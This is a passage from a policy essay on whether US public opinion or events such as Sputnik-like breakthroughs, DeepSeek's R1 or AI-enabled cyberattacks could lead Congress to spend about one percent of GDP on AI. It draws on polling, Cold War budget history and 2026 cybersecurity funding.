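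The Reagan Institute has consistently found more enthusiasm for military spending. *Record share of Americans support higher defense spending* (Robertson, 2024) reported that 88 percent of Republicans in the institute's annual survey wanted a larger defence budget. The *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (Reagan Institute, 2026), which began just after the November midterm elections, again found that a majority supported higher defence spending, even after respondents heard how it compares with other federal priorities.

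These results can be consistent with YouGov's. Someone who would like defence spending to rise by 5 percent can truthfully tell the Reagan Institute that it should rise and tell YouGov that a 28 percent increase is too much. The polls also differed in their timing and surrounding questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from naming the sum. Still, people who support "more" spending may not support a particular amount.

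Voters often don't know how much the government already spends. Stars and Stripes (2024) noted that many Americans who wanted more military spending overestimated the current level. People quite likely overestimate government spending on AI too, since they often hear about AI investment in the hundreds of billions. If so, telling them the true figure could raise support for an increase, but it would also make the proposed increase, about a hundredfold, look more alarming.

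Arguments about national advantage increase public support only a little. The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) interviewed 2,507 adults in October and November 2025. According to Liberty Nation's *Five Take Aways From the Reagan National Defense Survey*, 27 percent thought it was a good idea to use more AI in the military. The figure rose to 38 percent when they heard that experts believed AI could give the United States a strategic advantage. Even after hearing this argument and none against it, most respondents did not support the idea.

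Climate policy gives a better idea of how support falls as the price rises, because pollsters have asked people about bills they would pay themselves. In November 2018, AP-NORC asked Americans how they would vote on a monthly fee on their electricity bills to combat climate change, and varied the amount. At $1 a month, 57 percent said they would vote for it, but at $40 only 23 percent did.

| What people were asked to support | Stated cost | In favour |
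|---|---|---|
| More tax money for science and technology (2026) | None | 68% |
| Federal funding for AI research (2025) | None | 46.5% |
| A larger defence budget (2026) | $249 billion in total | 30% |
| A climate fee (2018) | $12 a year per household | 57% |
| The same climate fee at a higher rate (2018) | $480 a year per household | 23% |
| AI spending at the threshold | $2,300 a year per household | Not asked |

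The average cost of an AI programme at the threshold would be nearly five times the higher climate fee. Support for AI may not fall with cost in the same way, because the issues differ and a tax that depends on income is easier to bear than a flat fee. Majority support at $2,300 would still be surprising for a cause that attracts 46.5 percent when it appears to be free.

### A question that would measure willingness to pay

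Economists have long used surveys to estimate what people would pay for things that aren't sold. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, researchers working for the state asked Americans what they would pay to prevent another like it. The median household would have paid a one-time tax of about $31, or roughly $2.8 billion nationally. The oil industry disputed the method, and in 1993 a government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow set standards for such surveys. The panel recommended asking people how they would vote on a specific proposal at a specific cost, and reminding them that they would have less money for other things.

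A question about AI could follow the same advice:

> The federal government now spends about $3 billion a year on AI research, or about $20 per household. Congress is considering a plan to spend $310 billion a year for five years to build more capable AI systems. To pay for it, a household with your income would owe about $1,200 more in federal tax each year. You would have that much less for other things. If you could vote on this plan today, would you vote for or against it?

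The question uses $1,200 because the average of $2,300 would mislead most respondents. Rich households pay much more tax than others. The middle fifth of households pays roughly a tenth of federal taxes, and if it paid the same share of the $310 billion, each of those households would owe about $1,160. The pollster would need to calculate a different figure for each income group.

Some respondents, chosen at random, should hear that Congress would pay for the plan by cutting another programme. Taking $310 billion a year from Medicaid, for example, would cut federal spending on the programme by nearly half. Others should hear that the government would borrow the money, as Congress has done for most recent emergencies. Borrowing would probably attract the most support, because respondents would see no immediate loser.

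The pollster should also vary the purpose and the amount. Offering different groups the same tax bill for building AI, for safety work or for helping displaced workers would show which purpose voters value most. Varying the amount for one purpose would show the cost at which support falls below half. If that cost averaged $100 a year per household, for instance, a majority would support a programme of about $13 billion a year, which is several times current spending but only 0.04 percent of GDP.

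Even this question would probably overstate support, because people tend to promise more in surveys than they actually pay. They would also answer before opponents of a $1,200 tax rise had begun to campaign, and those opponents could easily raise money for advertisements.

### Opinion outside the United States

In other countries, pollsters have mostly asked people how they feel about AI, and seldom whether they would pay for it. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, among the highest shares in the survey. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16 percent.

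South Korea's government tripled its AI budget in a single year, to nearly 0.4 percent of GDP. The public's low concern about AI probably made that easier, since legislators had little reason to fear a backlash. But Germans were also much less worried than Americans, and Germany has no AI budget on that scale. Low concern seems to remove an obstacle to spending without creating demand for it.

### How far legislators have to follow

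Public opinion influences budgets. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) compared several hundred changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with later changes in policy. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in about two thirds of cases, and more often when the change in opinion was large or the issue was prominent. Larry Bartels's *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making* (1991) examined congressional votes on President Reagan's first defence budget and estimated that public demand for a stronger military had added about $17 billion, or roughly a tenth, to defence appropriations.

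Legislators still have a good deal of freedom to go against public opinion. Congress funded Apollo through years when most Americans doubted that it was worth the cost, and it rescued the banks in 2008 although voters hated the idea. The bank vote later hurt some members politically. Bob Bennett, a Republican senator from Utah, lost his party's nomination in 2010, when activists at the state convention held his support for the rescue against him.

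Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) argues that members of Congress worry less about what voters think now than about what an opponent could make them think at the next election. Members are most at risk when voters notice a cost, blame the government for it, and can connect it to their representative's vote. An income tax surcharge for AI would meet all three conditions. If Congress borrowed the money instead, the cost would be much harder to notice, and legislators could support the programme more safely.

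Even if a government borrowed the money, residents could still see the data centres, hear the cooling fans and blame them for higher electricity bills. Ortutay and Sanders write that data centres had become prominent in major races before the 2026 midterms. Voters can also object to sums far smaller than the threshold. *Americans Want a Budget that Prioritizes Programs Cut by President Trump*, by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 62 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on renovating the White House. The best-known part of that work is a $400 million ballroom, and private donors are paying for much of the renovation. One year of AI spending at the threshold would cost as much as 775 such ballrooms, so it would be very hard to keep out of the news.

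#### Would party leaders change voters' minds?

Voters often take their views from politicians they trust. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed this in *Party over Policy* (2003), in which students read about a generous or a strict welfare programme. Liberal students supported even the strict programme if they believed Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported even the generous one if they believed Republicans did. If leaders of both parties endorsed a national AI programme, support might rise quickly.

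AI is unusually open to this kind of leadership because the parties have not yet settled into opposing positions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports whether respondents thought Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled each of eight issues better than President Trump. Democrats and Republicans differed by 65 points on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight, and by 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In the September AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI.

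Leaders may not be able to win a majority for spending one percent of GDP on AI, partly because Democrats and Republicans tend to favour different reasons for it. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to support federal money for AI research, but only 34 percent of Democrats told Pew Research Center that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Leaders might therefore lose Democrats if they present the programme as a race with China, or Republicans if they present it as public research.

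The other reason is that party loyalty has not protected AI projects so far. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, and his administration has strongly promoted data centres. The share of Republicans opposed to new data centres nearby still rose from 39 to 54 percent between the two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Voters seem to rely on their leaders most when they know little else about an issue, but they know something about a building near their home, and they would understand a tax bill at least as easily.

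If only one party endorsed the programme, that party's voters would probably become more favourable and the other party's would turn against it, as the split over the 2027 defence increase suggests. One party's support might be enough to pass a reconciliation bill, but the programme would be at risk each time the majority changed.

### How opinion changes as spending rises

The polls also describe opinion at today's level of spending, which is tiny. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued that people mostly judge whether they want more or less than the government now provides, much as a thermostat compares the temperature of a room with its setting. He wrote the relationship roughly as:

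R = P* − P

*P** is the public's preferred level of spending, *P* is the actual level, and *R* is what pollsters measure when they ask whether the government should spend more or less. If spending rises and the preferred level stays the same, *R* falls, and people start to say the government spends too much.

Suppose a typical voter would like the government to spend $20 billion a year on AI. Spending is now about $3 billion, so *R* is +17, and this voter tells a pollster that Congress should spend more. If Congress then appropriates $310 billion, *R* becomes −290, and the same voter wants a huge cut, even though their preferred amount is still $20 billion. So we can't infer support for spending at the threshold from the 46.5 percent who support federal funding today, or from the 68 percent who want more money for science.

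Wlezien and Stuart Soroka later found this pattern in Britain and Canada as well as the United States, in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). It is strongest in areas that get voters' attention, such as defence and health, and weak or absent in areas that get little. AI research probably gets little attention now, but it would get more if spending on it reached one percent of GDP.

When the US raised defence spending by about one percent of GDP under Reagan, public support for further increases fell sharply. Spending grew from just under 5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1980 to about 6 percent in 1985. In 1980 more than half of Americans told the General Social Survey that the country was spending too little on defence. By 1985 only about one in seven said so, and many more thought it was spending too much. Congress responded to this shift in opinion, and the defence budget, adjusted for inflation,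 fell in each of the next few years.

That build-up began with much more public support than an AI programme has now, and the support lasted about five years, the same length of time as Cotra's project. Some of the reversal had other causes, such as worry about budget deficits and reports of Pentagon waste, including a coffee maker that cost more than $7,000. But an AI programme would also add to the deficit, and an agency that had to spend a hundred times its previous budget would almost certainly waste some of the money.

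The level of spending voters prefer can also rise, sometimes very fast. The demand for more defence spending in 1980 came just months after the seizure of American hostages in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Only a few years earlier, after the Vietnam War, more Americans had wanted to cut the defence budget than to increase it.

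## Would a rival's breakthrough unlock the money?

Hostile acts made Americans want more defence spending in 1980. A rival's technical success is a milder provocation, but it has led Congress to spend more before. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Within a year, Congress had created a space agency, begun paying for science education and given the Pentagon more money for missiles. People who want a national AI effort often hope for another "Sputnik moment", but the original raised less money than its reputation suggests. The first year's response came to about half of one percent of GDP, most of it military.

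### What the response to Sputnik cost

Sputnik was a 184-pound metal sphere that circled the earth about every 90 minutes and sent out a radio signal. According to NASA's history of the period, President Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air". He had reasons for calm that he couldn't make public. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*, explains that American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956. The pictures showed that the Soviets were still testing long-range missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them.

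The pressure to spend grew anyway. On 3 November the Soviets launched a second satellite, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog. Four days later the National Security Council discussed an alarming report from the Gaither committee, which Eisenhower had appointed to study fallout shelters. The committee had gone far beyond that subject and recommended spending an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year on defence for five years, not counting shelters. US GDP was about $480 billion, so the top of that range was about one percent of GDP. Eisenhower thought so much spending would damage the economy, and eventually accepted an increase of about $2 billion.

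In his *Annual Budget Message to the Congress* (1958), Eisenhower planned to spend $2.8 billion more on missiles, nuclear ships, research and education in fiscal 1959 than in 1957. In January 1958 he asked Congress for $1.26 billion of this at once, to speed up missiles and air defences (N.Z. Press Association's *Eisenhower Asks For Funds For Missiles*), and Congress approved it in February. He expected to recover $1.5 billion of the $2.8 billion by buying fewer aircraft and older weapons, and he also proposed cuts to civil programmes. He forecast a small surplus, but a recession produced a deficit of more than $12 billion, upsetting the budget far more than Sputnik did.

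The two famous laws of 1958 were cheap. Eisenhower signed the act creating NASA on 29 July, and the agency opened on 1 October with a budget of about $340 million. Its staff and much of its money came from existing programmes. The National Defense Education Act followed on 2 September and provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, fellowships and teaching. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, with the idea of presenting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances.

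| Response | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Gaither committee's proposal, without shelters | $3–5 billion | 0.6–1% |
| Defence increase that Eisenhower accepted | about $2 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's first budget | $0.34 billion | 0.07% |
| Science education law | about $0.25 billion | 0.05% |
| NASA's largest budget, fiscal 1965 | $5.3 billion | 0.7% |

NASA's budget was still under $1 billion in fiscal 1961. Eisenhower had told Republican leaders in 1958 that he would rather have a good missile than hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon". The large increases came after the Soviets put a man in orbit in April 1961 and President Kennedy promised a Moon landing. Kennedy asked for only $531 million extra in the first year, about 0.1 percent of GDP, and warned that the programme would need another $7 billion to $9 billion over the following five years. NASA's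 budget reached 0.7 percent of GDP only after two Soviet firsts in space, a change of president and several years of increases.

### The missile gap

Sputnik also helped persuade Americans that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles. The Gaither committee's findings reached the Washington Post in December 1957. Around then, the CIA was predicting that the Soviets would have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and Air Force intelligence was predicting 500. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Kennedy preferred the Air Force's numbers. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him blaming "penny-pinching budget cutbacks" for America's position, and notes that it became clear after he took office that there was no gap.

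The Arms Control Association traces the error partly to how analysts framed their forecasts. They estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians treated that figure as the number the Soviets would build. The Air Force also stood to gain from a high estimate, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev deliberately exaggerated his arsenal. Claims about Chinese AI have similar weaknesses. Outsiders can't easily count the chips in Chinese laboratories, and American companies may win government contracts or lighter regulation by warning about China.

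Despite the scare, defence spending fell as a share of GDP, from about 10 percent in fiscal 1958 to about 9 percent in fiscal 1962. The defence budget was already so large after the Korean War that two presidents could pay for much of the missile programme by cutting other purchases. The Pentagon's budget is now a much smaller share of the economy, so it has less room to absorb a large AI programme.

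### How a satellite became a political issue

Sputnik was easy to understand. People went outside to look for it, and they didn't need an expert to explain that the Soviets had been first. Its connection to weapons was also obvious, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Richard Russell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Russians had "the ultimate weapon".

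The Democrats controlled Congress and had much to gain from blaming a Republican president. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch. His hearings opened on 25 November and included 73 witnesses. Another Democratic senator, Stuart Symington, had already blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts, and both men were leading candidates for their party's presidential nomination in 1960.

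They could also attack the administration's decision to keep its scientific satellite separate from its military rockets. The deputy defence secretary admitted to Eisenhower that an army rocket could have launched a satellite at least a year earlier. The head of the satellite project, John Hagen, testified that he had asked for higher priority in 1955 and received no answer (NASA). On 6 December the project's rocket rose about a yard and exploded in front of the press.

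Historians disagree about how much Sputnik frightened the public. Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, thinks only "hysteria" begins to capture the mood. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic and that politicians and journalists created the crisis, with help from scientists and arms makers who wanted funding. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79 to 57 percent between January and November 1957, but a recession and the conflict over school desegregation in Little Rock also hurt him. If Mieczkowski is right, a foreign AI breakthrough could lead to more spending without a public panic, provided prominent politicians saw an advantage in raising the alarm.

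Some of the pressure eased when the army launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

### What followed DeepSeek

The closest AI equivalent so far came on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that worked through problems step by step about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's underlying model cost only about $5.6 million. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

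In May 2024, before R1 appeared, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and three colleagues from both parties had already proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on civilian AI research. That is about 0.1 percent of GDP, a tenth of the threshold. After R1 appeared, Schumer warned that a country that fell behind China in AI would fall behind everywhere. But in March 2025 Congress funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year at roughly existing levels, and the National Science Foundation received the same amount as the year before. In his next budget, the president proposed less funding for AI research.

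Legislators mostly responded with investigations and restrictions. Within weeks, members introduced bills to ban DeepSeek from government devices and to cut off AI trade with China. A House science subcommittee held a hearing on the company in April, and the House committee on China published a report accusing DeepSeek of spying, stealing American technology and evading export controls.

The government tightened the export controls in 2025 and then loosened them. In April the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers under earlier limits. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

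The large spending announcements came from companies. The day after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle went to the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. They had clearly prepared the plan before the release. In early February, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to invest about $75 billion and $100 billion in 2025. Together with Microsoft's and Meta's, these plans came to around $320 billion, or about one percent of US GDP, although some of the money would be spent in other countries. DeepSeek probably caused little of this spending, but it didn't discourage the companies, so Congress could leave the response to them.

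DeepSeek's success was also a poor argument for a huge public budget. R1 matched an American product already on sale, and OpenAI released a cheaper reasoning model to its free users eleven days after R1's release. If a Chinese company could catch up for $5.6 million, a legislator might reasonably ask why the United States needed $310 billion. The $5.6 million left out research, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, but few people remembered that. R1 also had no obvious connection to a weapon. Officials worried about what the app did with Americans' data and how it censored answers, and they could deal with both by banning it.

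South Korea did spend money. Politicians there spoke of a "DeepSeek shock", and in May 2025 the National Assembly passed an extra budget with nearly 2 trillion won for AI, much of it for chips. That was about 0.07 percent of GDP. The much larger increase for 2026 followed. Unlike the United States, South Korea could not slow China by restricting Nvidia's exports, so it had fewer alternatives to public spending.

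### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, by coincidence the anniversary of Sputnik's launch. The name follows an executive order from the week before telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he assigned it to coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World".

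*Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists the group's members. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries are also members. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Sacks advise from outside government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

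This is a senior group, but Trump announced no budget for it. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that he did not explain what powers it would have. Its first task is to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and recommendations will follow on how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. Under its charter, it must also prevent "overregulation". The government can do all of this with existing staff. NASA, by contrast, began with its own law, more than 8,000 employees and money from Congress.

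Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and he has rejected AI executives' proposals for a coordinated slowdown. He could still use the report to argue for money. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the legal deadline for the president's next budget request. A large sum for AI in that request would be the first sign that the task force was doing more than coordinating.

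The Pentagon has also renamed its AI office on Trump's orders. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the office to publish more about its work, as it used to.

### Why hasn't fear of China produced a demand for money?

Three times as many Americans tell Pew that China is ahead in AI as say the United States is, yet there is no popular campaign for a crash programme. One likely reason is that few political leaders say China is winning, and fewer still blame Washington for spending too little. In 1957 senators insisted that the country was behind, but at a hearing in June 2026 members of both parties spoke of keeping America's lead (Quaggin, 2026, in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*).

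Republicans make the China argument most often, but they have held the White House since 2025, so they can hardly accuse the government of neglect. They also tend to prefer private solutions. An opinion piece by Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, has a headline about doing "whatever it takes" to win the AI race, but its summary credits success to "smart policy, not government control" (Babin, 2026, in *Trump sees the China threat*).

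Democrats have reason to complain about cuts to science. The two parties divided sharply over research funding at a July hearing (ChinaTechNews, 2026, in *US pushes AI science race against China*). Witnesses at another hearing a few weeks earlier warned that the cuts could erode America's technological edge (Magnier, 2026, in *US must innovate faster to counter China's tech rise, lawmakers told*). But restoring a few billion dollars of university grants would satisfy most of these complaints. The White House's own response to China was a plan to redirect existing research funds (Chow, 2026, in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists*).

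In January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers under a Republican president, as they did in 1957. An ambitious committee chair could hold hearings like Johnson's and blame the administration for a Chinese success. But Democratic voters care less than Republicans about leading in AI and tend to worry more about the companies that would receive the money. A Democratic chair might get more attention by investigating those companies.

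The belief that China is ahead also isn't tied to a particular event or danger. Most Americans who hold it use American AI products and have noticed no harm from being second. Siskind (2026) argues in *China's Sputnik moment* that today's equivalent of Sputnik is an AI model trained in China. But new models appear every few weeks, and the differences between them usually mean little to anyone who doesn't follow test scores.

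### Cheaper ways to respond

A government that thinks it is behind can try to speed itself up, slow its rival down, find out more or make a deal. Only speeding itself up needs a budget anywhere near one percent of GDP, and the government can try to do even that cheaply by deregulating.

| Response | Approximate added cost per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy at the threshold | $310 billion | 1% |
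| Doubling all US intelligence spending | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| Tripling the budget of the export-control agency | $0.4 billion | 0.001% |
| Treaty inspections on the scale of the UN nuclear agency | $0.5 billion, shared | under 0.002% |
| Deregulation | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The cheaper options impose burdens that don't appear in the budget. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, the company wrote off about $4.5 billion in one quarter. If the government waives environmental rules for data centres, the people who live nearby bear the consequences. Legislators find such measures easier than a subsidy because they don't have to raise taxes or borrow. Export controls also take effect immediately, while a data centre takes a year or more to build.

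Espionage can show whether a race is necessary. In 1954 Eisenhower approved the U-2 programme at an estimated cost of $35 million. Its photographs gave him the confidence to resist a proposal that would have cost up to $5 billion a year. Better intelligence on Chinese AI could instead persuade a president to spend more if it showed a real Chinese lead, but the president might be unable to publish the evidence. Eisenhower could not publish his, and he lost much of the public argument.

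Negotiation costs little money but is hard to arrange, particularly for a country that believes it is losing. Its rival has less reason to accept limits, and politicians at home may call any agreement a surrender.

Export controls work only while the rival needs foreign technology. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on Nvidia chips, and its founder had complained that chip restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money. That dependence gave Washington a good reason to prefer controls to subsidies. If a Chinese company took a clear lead using only Chinese chips, controls would lose most of their effect, and the case for public spending would be stronger than it was in 2025.

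### When a breakthrough becomes a military threat

A Chinese lead in science or consumer products would probably lead to more hearings and some research money. American companies would have strong commercial reasons to catch up. If they did within months, the pressure on Congress would fade, as it did after the United States launched its first satellite.

A demonstration of military AI could have a much larger effect. Suppose China filmed an exercise in which AI-directed drones destroyed defences like Taiwan's, or showed that it could reliably track the submarines the United States depends on to deter a nuclear attack. Voters would understand either demonstration without knowing anything about AI, and the opposition would immediately ask why the Pentagon had nothing similar.

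Even then, much of the money might not go to AI. After Sputnik, most of the new spending went to missiles and protecting bombers. After a drone demonstration, Congress would probably buy air defences and more drones. AI would receive a large share only if officials persuaded legislators that China's advantage came from a better model and that the answer was more computing power. The government could also rent or requisition that computing power from companies instead of building its own.

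These demonstrations would still fall within the question, though barely, because a test or an exercise is neither a war nor an imminent attack. That would change if China used the system against Taiwan, or threatened to use it during a confrontation with the United States, because legislators would then be funding a conflict. A long military build-up would be harder to classify. In 1957, for example, the Gaither committee warned that American bombers might be almost completely vulnerable by 1959, which was frightening but did not mean an attack was imminent.

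A military threat can unlock much more money than a rival's breakthrough. In July 1961, when the Soviets were threatening to force Western troops out of Berlin, Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.2 billion for the armed forces. That was six times what he had first requested for the Moon programme two months earlier, and Congress approved it in August.

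## Would an AI-enabled attack, an accident or mass job loss unlock the money?

A rival's breakthrough hurts nobody directly, and the pressure on Congress fades once American companies catch up. An AI-enabled attack, a serious accident or a wave of layoffs would do direct harm, and legislators have been most willing to spend when voters were already losing money. Mass job loss is the most likely of the three to lead to spending of more than one percent of GDP. Attacks have led to that much spending only when wars followed them, and governments usually respond to accidents with rules.

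### What Congress paid after earlier attacks

On 14 September 2001, three days after terrorists killed almost 3,000 people in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania, Congress approved $40 billion in emergency spending with no votes against. The sum was about 0.4 percent of GDP, and at least half had to go toward recovery from the attacks. A week later Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in grants and offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

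The spending that followed was larger but slower. Defence spending rose from about 3 percent of GDP in fiscal 2001 to almost 4 percent in 2005, by which time American troops were fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. Domestic security cost less. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart estimate its extra direct cost at about $690 billion over the decade, or around half of one percent of GDP a year, some of which private companies paid. Even after September 11, extra public spending would not have passed one percent of GDP without the two wars, and an AI programme that depended on a war would fall outside the question.

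Intrusions into computer networks have led to far less spending. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update and used it to enter at least nine federal agencies. President Biden proposed about $10 billion for federal cybersecurity and computer systems. Congress provided $650 million for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, and $1 billion for the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies replace old systems. Together these amounts equaled 0.007 percent of GDP, and they were part of a pandemic relief law more than a thousand times as large. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the fund needed an extension in a stopgap bill in September 2026.

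In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut the pipeline for about five days, and drivers queued for petrol. The government first responded with security rules for pipeline companies. That November's infrastructure law included about $2 billion for cybersecurity, less than 0.01 percent of a year's GDP. Half of that was for state and local governments over four years.

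The sum was probably small because the Colonial pipeline was private and its owner could restart it within a week. The attackers had also entered through an old account with a stolen password, a weakness that costs very little to fix. Voters did notice the attack, so a lack of public attention doesn't explain the small sum.

### What governments did about AI and hacking in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview to the public because its tests showed the model could find hidden software flaws faster than any earlier tool. According to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five large banks on 7 April. A small group of vetted companies received access to the model for defensive work. The president's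 economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the release until officials had "figured everything out" (Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*). Canada's central bank held a similar meeting with its banks and Britain's planned one, and none of these steps required a vote.

Four days before the briefing, the president proposed a budget that would cut $707 million from CISA and raise defence spending to $1.5 trillion, according to Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*. CyberScoop found a smaller CISA cut of $361 million in another budget document.

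In June, two months after the Mythos briefing, House appropriators still proposed only $2.4 billion for CISA, which Democrats called a $250 million cut (CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*). Republicans said they were removing duplicate contracts and positions, and they included $31 million to fill critical posts. The full committee approved the bill 34 to 27 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Homeland Security Appropriations Act*, 2026). CISA would receive about 2.4 percent of total homeland security funding, which House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026) puts at $99.5 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's defence bill included about twenty times CISA's sum for additional munitions alone.

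These cuts are weaker evidence than they seem. They began before AI hacking became a prominent concern, and Trump's allies have long disliked CISA, partly because of its work on election misinformation. The warnings about AI did not overcome that hostility. Congress never considered a large programme of AI defence, so the cuts don't show that it would refuse one.

Democrats want to reverse the cuts to federal cybersecurity when they take control of Congress in January. CISA has lost nearly a third of its staff, and Bennie Thompson, who is in line to chair the House Homeland Security Committee, wants to speed up hiring and extend cybersecurity grants to states and cities (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Senator Mark Warner has a bill to restore money for a service that shares threat information with state and local governments (DiMolfetta, 2026,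 *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). All of this would probably cost at most a few billion dollars a year.

Congress has struggled to renew even a cybersecurity law that costs almost nothing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share details of attacks. Industry and members of both parties want a long-term renewal. Starks reports that the main obstacle has been one senator, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. The law was due to expire again on 11 December.

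Warnings of AI-enabled attacks have seldom included a request for public money. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for such attacks, including on hospitals and water plants (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June statement that gave the same timescale and urged company boards to check that their defences would work in a real incident. Both warnings leave most of the work and cost to the systems' owners.

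The Binance theft also appears not to have led any legislature to appropriate money. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. The attackers had hijacked an AI tool, but the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. The losses fell on a private exchange, and governments usually respond to such thefts with indictments, sanctions and attempts to trace the money.

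### What new encryption would cost

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

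The government had already responded with advice. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to switch faster to quantum-resistant encryption (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight large technology companies made a similar appeal to all organizations that day (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had received a briefing and that "it's a big deal".

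Unusually for an AI threat, part of the remedy has an official price. In OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), the White House budget office estimated that moving priority federal systems to the new encryption between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion. As a share of one year's GDP, in billions of dollars, that is:

7.1 ÷ 31,000 ≈ 0.023 percent

The total averages about $650 million a year over the eleven years, or 0.002 percent of GDP. A government spending one percent of GDP a year on AI would cover that total in a little over eight days.

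The estimate is rough and leaves out military and intelligence systems. Even if including them doubled the cost, rushing the work doubled it again, and Congress paid for everything in a single year, the bill would be $28 billion, or 0.09 percent of GDP. Banks, hospitals and telephone companies would also have to replace their own encryption, at their own expense unless Congress decided to subsidize them.

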